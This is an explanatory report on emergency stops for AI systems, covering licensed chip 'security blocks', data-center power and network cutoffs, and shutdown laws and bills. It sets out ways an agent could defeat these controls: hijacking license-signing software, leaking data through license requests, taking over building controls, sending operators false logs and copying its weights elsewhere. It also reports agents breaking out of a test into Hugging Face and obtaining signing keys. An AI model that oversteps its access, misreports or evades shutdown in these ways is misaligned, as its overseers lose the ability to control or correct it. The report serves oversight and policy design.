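A single module gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and does that job only while it has an allowance. A block works as follows:

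1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the license issuer, which might be a regulator.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs the nonce with a secret private key. The signed nonce is the license.
5. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
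6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation and stops working at zero.

An attacker can't record a license and reuse it later, because each license is valid for only one nonce. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any of several trillion earlier ones is less than one in 10²⁴.

The manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody can replace it later. The chip holds no secret that an attacker could extract and use to make licenses. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

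### What it would take to unlock a chip

Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could trick a block into accepting a false license by firing a laser at the block, or disturbing its voltage, just as it checks the license. But the project would have to do this to thousands of blocks, which could make their checks at random times.

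The attacker could also rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and repairing circuits, but the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for most of these tools to edit precisely. Petrie would also put the security transistors next to the ones doing useful work, so that a mistake in editing would damage the chip. In most computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, but here the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without breaking it, and then repeat the work on each additional chip.

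Thousands of blocks give much less protection against a flaw they all share. One faulty signature check could open every block on every chip, just as poor maintenance disabled both of Salem's breakers. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on one chip, including a block that uses no cryptography.

That block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each license has to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years and about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would have seen up to half of the bits. To forge a license, the eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. Trying them all at one guess per second would take about a year.

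Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once a block includes protection against these attacks. Some of that protection hides secrets, which Petrie's main design doesn't store, but detecting voltage and laser attacks would take extra circuitry. Even if each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 percent of an H100, so their size seems a smaller problem than the possibility of a shared flaw.

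An AI agent running on the chip has no laser or ion beam, so it is a weaker attacker than a smuggler in that respect, but it might still be able to disturb the voltage. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors that researchers disclosed in 2019, used software with administrative rights to lower the voltage and cause errors in protected code. A licensed chip would need to prevent the programs it runs from controlling its voltage.

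### How long a license should last

Suppose a chip's license lasts 24 hours and the issuer renews it every 6 hours. Each renewal resets the remaining time to 24 hours, which falls to 18 by the next renewal. If the issuer decides to stop renewing, the chip runs for another 18 to 24 hours, depending on when the license was last renewed.

The same reserve protects the chip's owner if the issuer has an outage. An outage that begins just before a renewal leaves the chip with 18 hours, so the chip can keep running through any outage shorter than that. The chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal, because no license arrives in either case, so it will also run for at least 18 hours after a refusal.

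The table shows the effect of shortening the license. The last column assumes 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, and a separate signature for every block.

| License lasts | Renewed every | Runs after a refusal for | Survives any outage shorter than | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 18 hours | 4,600 |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 to 6 hours | 5 hours | 28,000 |
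| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 111,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 to 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.7 million |

With one-hour licenses, a two-hour outage would leave every chip idle for 60 to 75 minutes. If computing time costs $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would waste $300,000 to $375,000, not counting lost work or harm to people relying on the interrupted services. With six-hour licenses, the same outage would cost nothing. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore communication by satellite or bring in the licenses on a storage device.

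A license that lasts for days expires too late to help in many emergencies. Even a one-hour license could have run out too late to protect Hugging Face's credentials. The issuer could also send a signed command to stop immediately, which would help in a data center with cooperative staff, but a hostile owner could block it. Licensing is better suited to chips that nobody can find or reach by other means.

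Petrie's blocks complicate the calculation because they count operations instead of hours. A chip with 24 hours' allowance at full speed would last 48 hours at half speed. An owner could also keep it powered but idle for a month and then use the whole allowance. After a refusal, the issuer knows how much work the chip has left but not when it will stop.

The allowance also goes back to zero when the chip loses power. If a data center had a power failure while the issuer was unreachable, its chips couldn't resume work, however much allowance they had before. This would help someone trying to stop an AI system, because the chip would stay blocked after its power returned until the issuer approved a new license.

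### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware on a four-step scale, based on a review of published work. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account. Using software to check a chip's location is "near-term", which means it needs engineering but no basic research. Built-in off-switches and remote disablement are one step further away, rated "requires R&D", Ansari's category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is "speculative", the lowest rating.

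| Design | Parts that exist | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | Formally verified hypervisors, and devices that require several people's approval | The separated cores, and the machinery that disconnects or destroys equipment |
| Embedded off-switches | Small circuits that check signatures or generate random numbers | Security blocks inside an AI chip |
| CNAS's security module | Chips that accept only approved firmware | A tamper-resistant module that requires a license |
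| Licensing through firmware | The security features it needs, apparently present on the H100 | The licensing firmware |

Chip makers already sell licenses for some hardware features. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which turns on extra functions of a processor after purchase. It shows that a license can control what a chip does, but its customers have little reason to spend a lot of money attacking it.

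Estimates of how soon licensing could work differ mainly because they assume different attackers. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, thinks existing chips could support a firmware version within a year, but expects someone with expensive equipment might defeat it. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequately secure hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for the chips to become widespread. If companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

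The closest thing to a built-in off-switch in wide use is a tool for finding chips. In November 2026, NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips, covered more than 100,000 data-center processors. The company will require specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, but doesn't describe it as able to turn a chip off. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, stresses that a chip found in the wrong place would also keep working normally under the software it proposes.

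Industry statements about what is feasible may be unreliable. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called proposed location-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that NVIDIA staff told him they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment.

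### Whether a built-in switch is a vulnerability

NVIDIA rejected hardware kill switches altogether in August 2025. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips allowed hidden access. NVIDIA's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches and argues that they never should.

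NVIDIA mainly argues that an off-switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and everything else that uses its chips. It says software flaws can be fixed, but a switch in the hardware would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

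Part of this argument is about secrecy, which these proposals avoid. Petrie has published the design, and CNAS says that licensing needs no secret monitoring or backdoors. A license block also has a different purpose from the Clipper Chip, since it stops computation and doesn't decrypt anything. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) cites the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops as a hardware control that works well. But that module protects the device for its owner, whereas an export license is meant to work against an owner who breaks the rules. NVIDIA's alternative is optional software under the user's control, which couldn't restrain such an owner.

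NVIDIA is right about permanence and central control. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure from the chip, but they all accept licenses from the same issuer. If thieves copied the issuer's private key, they could license every chip that relied on it, and nobody could change the public key in those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage. Requiring licenses only for data-center AI chips, as CNAS mostly does, would keep the switch out of game consoles and many other products on NVIDIA's list.

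### Who can withhold a license

A government that controlled the licenses could shut down another country's AI industry during a trade dispute. Ansari thinks many countries would reject this, and so rates remote disablement as politically speculative. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often the model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states but can't turn them off.

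One answer is to require several governments to sign each license. If five governments share control and a license needs all five signatures, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only three, three governments must refuse. A majority rule therefore protects better against abuse, while unanimity makes it easier to stop a dangerous system. Under unanimity, however, a broken signing service in one country also stops the chips everywhere.

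### Chips already in use

No one can add new circuits to chips that are already in data centers. A firmware update could add a weaker form of licensing to some of them, but the owner would have to install it, and an owner who planned to break the rules could refuse. CNAS suggests starting with chips about to be exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, because a government can make the firmware a condition of those sales.

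Old chips would gradually matter less. According to a study that Petrie cites, the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip needed a license, unlicensed chips would provide only about one twenty-eighth of the total after four years. But they would still provide as much computing power as existed when licensing began, far more than one rogue agent needs.

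### The license server as a weak point

Most faults in communication between a licensed chip and its license issuer stop the chip, so an agent that blocked or altered the messages would only prevent the chip it runs on from getting a license. But an agent that could make the issuer sign licenses could keep running indefinitely.

Thousands of chips would need license renewals every few hours, too many for a person to approve each one. Software would sign them automatically unless someone told it to stop, so refusing a license would start with a command to that software. An agent with administrative access to the software could make it ignore the command or could reverse it, so the stop path would still be in-band even though the switch was in the chip.

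This could easily happen if a company issued licenses for its own chips and ran the licensing service on the same cluster as its agents. The agents might also get hold of the signing keys, as some did at OpenAI. Petrie recommends keeping license keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. These prevent theft of the key, but a program with permission to use the module can still get licenses signed. The issuer therefore needs its own machines, staff accounts and network, and a way to halt all signing without relying on the signing software, such as physically disconnecting the module.

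Licensing also opens a channel out of data centers that would otherwise have no outside connection. Petrie estimates that a request for new licenses contains about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, and notes that operators may worry about data leaking out this way. An operator who had isolated a model from the internet would have to check that those numbers came from the security blocks. Keeping the issuer inside the data center would avoid the outside connection, but the operator would then have to protect the issuer from the model.

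## Cutting power and network connections to a data center

Nobody can yet buy a chip with a dependable off-switch, so many people count on cutting power to the whole building in an emergency. This sometimes works, depending on where the power is cut. Data center owners spend heavily on equipment that keeps the computers running when the grid fails, and it responds to a deliberate cut just as it would to an outage caused by a storm.

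### From the grid to the chip

Electricity passes through five stages on its way to a chip:

1. A high-voltage line feeds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
2. Switchgear, a set of cabinets containing large circuit breakers, connects the building either to the grid or to its own generators, which usually burn diesel.
3. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, holds batteries that cover the gap while the generators start.
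4. Distribution panels and power strips carry the current to each rack of servers.
5. Each server's power supply, and then regulators next to the chip, bring the voltage down to about one volt.

If the grid connection fails, the batteries take over within milliseconds and the generators usually carry the load within a minute. The site keeps computing during this sequence, which *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes.

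| Where someone cuts the power | What happens to the servers |
|---|---|
| The grid connection | They run on batteries, then on generators until the fuel is gone |
| The grid connection and the generators | They run on batteries for some minutes |
| The output of the UPS | They stop at once |
| One rack's power strips | That rack stops and the others carry on |

Large sites often have two of these chains side by side, so whoever makes the cut has to make it twice.

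A site drawing 30 megawatts from diesel generators burns very roughly 8,000 liters of fuel an hour, so a two-day store would hold nearly 400,000 liters. After that, a 30,000-liter tanker would have to arrive about every four hours. Turning the tankers away would stop the site, but it would take days because the site would first use up its stored fuel.

Some new data centers hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on backup diesel generators when its gas turbines went down for 24 hours in July.

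### What happened when Virginia's data centers left the grid

The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Grid records from Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, show that this happens easily.

In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line disturbed the voltage, and data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. Their own controls had switched them to backup power to protect the computers. The American Public Power Association reports that the utility's equipment disconnected none of them. According to Savalia, they stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

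At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, another line fault caused a larger transfer, sending about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced, according to Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. PJM says the transfer came in two waves because the first group of data centers to leave the grid pushed up the voltage, and a second group then left. An actual loss of supply can last much longer. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, cites Virginia's environment agency on a 2025 substation fire that left data centers on backup power for several days.

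Nobody was trying to stop the computers in any of these cases, but the backup equipment would have reacted the same way if someone had been. A reading of zero on the utility's meters wouldn't have confirmed that the servers were off either, because a site running on its own generators draws nothing from the grid.

A sudden cut can also disturb the grid. When a large load disappears, frequency and voltage both rise, according to NS Energy's account of the 2024 event. In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), Alison Silverstein, a former adviser at the federal energy regulator, warned that data centers' behavior could cause cascading outages across a region. That didn't happen in July 2026, when the grid lost about 4 percent of a demand close to 100,000 megawatts. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) reports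 that operators stabilized the grid within minutes and that PJM saw no effect on reliability. Disconnecting one 100-megawatt site would remove about one-fortieth as much load. The risk to the grid is therefore a weak objection to cutting off one data center, but a serious one to cutting off every data center in a region.

### The emergency button in the data hall

An emergency power-off button, the successor to the knob on IBM's mainframes, disconnects a room's computer equipment from the batteries and generators as well as the grid, so it works even when backup power would keep the equipment running after a grid cut. It also disconnects the room's dedicated cooling, according to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*.

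The emergency power-off (EPO) button is there mainly to protect firefighters. If they opened only the building's main breaker, the batteries could keep the racks powered while firefighters sprayed water on the equipment. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* stresses that firefighters need a fast, simple way to make sure the electrical system is off.

US rules don't require every data hall to have an emergency power-off button. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code relaxes the wiring rules for computer rooms that meet certain conditions, including having the button. For example, these rooms can leave cables loose under a raised floor. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2007) understood this to mean that a site doesn't have to install the button if it gives up the relaxed rules.

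Owners have good reason to avoid the emergency power-off button, because pressing it by mistake or out of malice shuts down the whole room. The 2011 edition of the code no longer required one at every main exit and let owners agree on a location with the local authority. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* adds that owners who met stricter conditions could omit the button if the authority agreed and firefighters had another way to disconnect the power. The way a data hall is cabled may therefore determine whether it has the button that would be most useful for stopping a rogue agent.

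### Breakers with a network connection

Computers control much of the equipment along the power chain. Controllers start the generators and switch the load between them and the grid. Many UPS units have network cards, and staff can open or close many large breakers from a screen. A building-management system often runs the cooling and collects readings from the other equipment. At some sites, the emergency power-off circuit is also connected to building systems. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes buttons attached to a fire panel or building control system that can cut the power automatically before the sprinklers start.

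An intruder in such a system might be able to cause a power cut but not prevent one, because a button wired directly to the breakers doesn't depend on the software. The button can still fail, for example if its circuit has no power. Many of these circuits, like the one used for Salem's manual shutdown, rely on a shunt trip, which needs current to open the breaker.

In 2022 the security company Armis disclosed flaws that let an attacker on the internet take over some of APC's Smart-UPS devices, a widely used line of battery backup units. An AI agent might not need such a flaw if its operator had given it access to the building's controls, perhaps to save energy on cooling.

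Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems that would carry out a shutdown order, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong. In a data center, for example, a screen might show a breaker as open when it is closed. Staff can guard against both dangers by going to the switchgear. Electricians routinely padlock a breaker open before working on a circuit, which prevents any remote command from closing it.

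Software can affect a data center's power equipment even without access to the controls. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in AI workloads' power use are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. The wear is unintended and would probably make cutting grid power more effective, since worn batteries are less likely to keep the data center running.

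### The Brown ladder

Colgan and colleagues place the power cut at the top of a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
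| 3 | Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutting down the data center | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | There are many routes to block, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
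| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues chose a case of this size because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilization were threatened.

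The law would matter in the middle-sized case. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, because the rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

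The US government has a quick way to take data centers off the grid, but it is meant to prevent blackouts and leaves the computers running. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that since May the Energy Department had issued six emergency authorizations that let PJM push data centers onto their own generators during periods of high demand.

A court order would probably be more effective if it were addressed to the data center's operator instead of the utility. The operator, unlike the utility, can open breakers downstream of the batteries and choose which racks to stop. Colgan and colleagues likewise regard the courts as the realistic route if private firms won't act, and cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop".

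### When a site-wide cut works

A site-wide cut works well if people know where the AI is running, no copies exist elsewhere, and the operator is willing to help. Staff can then open the right breakers by hand in minutes. If any of these conditions is not met, the cut may come too late or do nothing.

Finding where a model is running is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where developers train them.

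Copies can also appear quickly. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, take up one terabyte. An agent could send them to another site in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, or a little over two hours at one gigabit. The other site would also need suitable hardware, which may be the greater obstacle. Staff already standing at the breakers could cut the power before either transfer finished, but officials waiting for a judge probably couldn't. An agent that reaches its model through an online service would need to move even less, only its own program and a working credential.

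Once copies of the software have spread around the world, no single power or network cut will help. Vermeer's 2025 paper for RAND gives most emphasis to preventing that spread.

### Cutting the network instead

Disconnecting a data center from the internet stops an agent inside it from sending commands or copying itself to outside machines, but the servers there keep running unless their power is also cut.

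| | Cutting power after the batteries | Cutting every network link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent at that site | Stops | Keeps computing but can't reach anything outside |
| Jobs it has started elsewhere | Continue | Continue |
| Evidence in the servers' memory | Lost | Kept |
| Other customers' servers in the building | Stop abruptly and may lose data | Keep running, but nobody can reach them |
| Return to normal | Restart the servers and repair any damaged data | Reconnect the links |

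Many data centers rent space to dozens of companies, so cutting off the whole site harms people who have nothing to do with the agent. A hospital that keeps its patient records there would immediately lose access to them whether the power or the network was cut. Access would return as soon as someone restored the network connection, but after a power cut staff might have to repair the database first. A power cut could also take down a utility's outage software just as the grid was adjusting to the sudden drop in demand.

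The sites where a cut would do the most harm may also be the hardest to cut off. The electrical code makes an exception to its power-off rules for "critical operations data systems". IEEE's copy of the 2008 code has a separate article on power systems that have to keep running for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. Business continuity could cover a lot of ordinary companies.

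Feldgoise and colleagues observe that a broader intervention may do more collateral damage. With the operator's help, staff can disconnect only the agent's racks, or only their network cables, and leave the hospital's servers alone. If staff suspect that the agent is copying itself, it makes sense to cut its network links first. They can then examine the memory before turning off the power.

A network cut is easy to get wrong because one missed link is enough for the agent to get out. Cloud companies connect their own data centers with private fiber that doesn't pass through the public internet, and some sites have a cellular modem so that engineers can reach the management controllers when the main connection fails. Cutting every link also ends staff's remote access to those controllers and to the power strips, so someone needs to be in the building with a key to the switchgear before the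 links go down.

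## What laws and bills require of an AI shutdown

A law can specify what an emergency stop is allowed to depend on, as US rules do for the backup control-rod systems of some nuclear reactors. AI laws are much vaguer. Perez examined forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies and found that only seven had binding provisions on stopping an AI system.

Four of the seven apply to a service or its use, not to a running AI system. For example, one California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The other three, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a running system. But none of the instruments in force covers the servers an AI agent runs on, their chips or their power supply.

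The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold new models, but not to build a way of stopping one that is already running.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must let the people overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. This wording seems to allow both a switch wired to the power supply and an on-screen button that sends a message to the program it is meant to stop.

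Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to requiring independence. It calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which would rule out a stop button that an agent could disable. However, a recital only helps courts interpret the law and creates no duty. Recital 73 is also limited to deliberate or accidental interference by the system, and a button can fail for other reasons.

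The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Only the staff a company assigns to oversee its system have a right to the stop button. Governments have slower powers, such as a national authority's power to order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the authority may have to give the company up to 15 working days to comply. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

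The Act can also give the duty to one company and leave the controls with another. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the model. The original developer must give the new provider reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that this requirement mainly concerns certifying the system, not stopping it.

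### Emergency shutdown in Korea

Under a 2020 Korean law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But it doesn't have to build a shutdown mechanism in advance, because the science minister can only recommend one. An agency could therefore lawfully request a shutdown that a company has no quick way to carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work.

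Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident, but lets the company choose how to do it.

### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model, any further training and every modified version under the developer's control. The requirement didn't cover copies that other people ran on their own computers.

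The bill didn't specify how the shutdown should work, but it would also have required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in some circumstances. That could have provided a way to stop an AI from outside the developer's own systems.

California and New York have passed similar laws requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents. Under both laws, these incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to stop the model.

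### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9917. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain "a technical capability" to do four things:

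1. Stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition would exclude developers that only use a model internally or only publish its weights for download. The department would update the definitions every year and could widen them.

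The bill doesn't specify where the shutdown capability must be, what it may depend on or how quickly it must work. A company could apparently comply by using a shutdown command that runs on the same cluster as its agents, even if the agents had permission to change that cluster. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary and due 180 days after the bill became law, 90 days later than the binding rules. CISA could use the binding rules to require that the shutdown capability be independent of the systems it stops, but it wouldn't have to.

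#### Incidents and orders

The government could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- Unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
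- Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Companies would have to report any of these within 15 days of learning about it. Interference with a shutdown would count even if it did no damage, and the text doesn't require it to be deliberate. An agent that accidentally overloaded the service receiving its stop commands might qualify. Such reports would be valuable because public evidence is scarce. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which an AI system resisted interruption. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

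The bill is more thorough about confirmation. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Such a check might have revealed the model version that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be almost 15 times that. But a company earning $30 billion a year would take in about $82 million a day and could lose more by obeying a full shutdown order than by paying the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go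 to court, which might be the stronger threat.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out, but OpenAI could dispute this while they were still running.

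The bill was in a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Other proposals in Washington

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Shortly before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its main AI bills.

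Representative Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on September 24, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. These could describe an independent stop path in more detail than H.R. 9917 does.

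Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a model's release is easier than stopping one that thousands of companies already use, but it doesn't help once the model is running.

### Britain's refusal

The UK had no binding AI law as of July 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding emergency powers to a cybersecurity bill so that ministers could turn off data centers or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the proposal. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for similar powers.

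The government rejected the proposal in September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

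That is a good argument against expecting a British switch to stop a model running in Texas, but a weaker one against a power over data centers in Britain, where an agent might be running or might have copied itself. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason for not passing an AI law. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his comments followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

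### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already had two AI models taken offline without a kill-switch law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models.

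Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The government pointed to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards but published neither the order nor any specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, 19 days after the order.

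The stop worked because Anthropic ran the models and was willing to obey an order it disagreed with. Its staff could use ordinary software controls, so the episode is not evidence that those controls would work against a model that interfered with them. It also shows that a stop can be imprecise, since an order about foreigners removed the models from Americans too.

Lieu calls the June order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and argues that it shows the need for a proper law.

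| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, in an unpublished order | A public law |
| What must have happened | Unclear, though the government cited a bypass of safeguards | A covered incident |
| What the government can demand | An end to access by foreign nationals | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
| When service can resume | After the company blocked the bypass | Not specified |

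But the bill might not have authorized the June order, because a credible risk of an incident isn't enough for an emergency order under the bill. The government was worried about what people could do with the models, and nobody had shown that either model had caused serious damage, hidden anything or escaped control. Unless Congress changed the text, officials facing the same situation might have to use export controls again.

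### Mistaken and political shutdowns

A government could order a shutdown on bad evidence. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department did not reply within five days. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to answer, and longer if the company then went to court. Suspending every disputed order would defeat the purpose of a shutdown in a real emergency. A better compromise might be an order that expires after a few days unless the department renews it and gives reasons.

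A government could also use the power against a company it disliked. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to make this a real concern. An agent that deletes its owner's email against instructions is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and the agents of large AI companies may do something like that every week. The order would have to be proportionate, the department would have to report it to Congress, and a federal appeals court could review it. However, public-records laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill, so outsiders might be unable to judge whether an order was justified.

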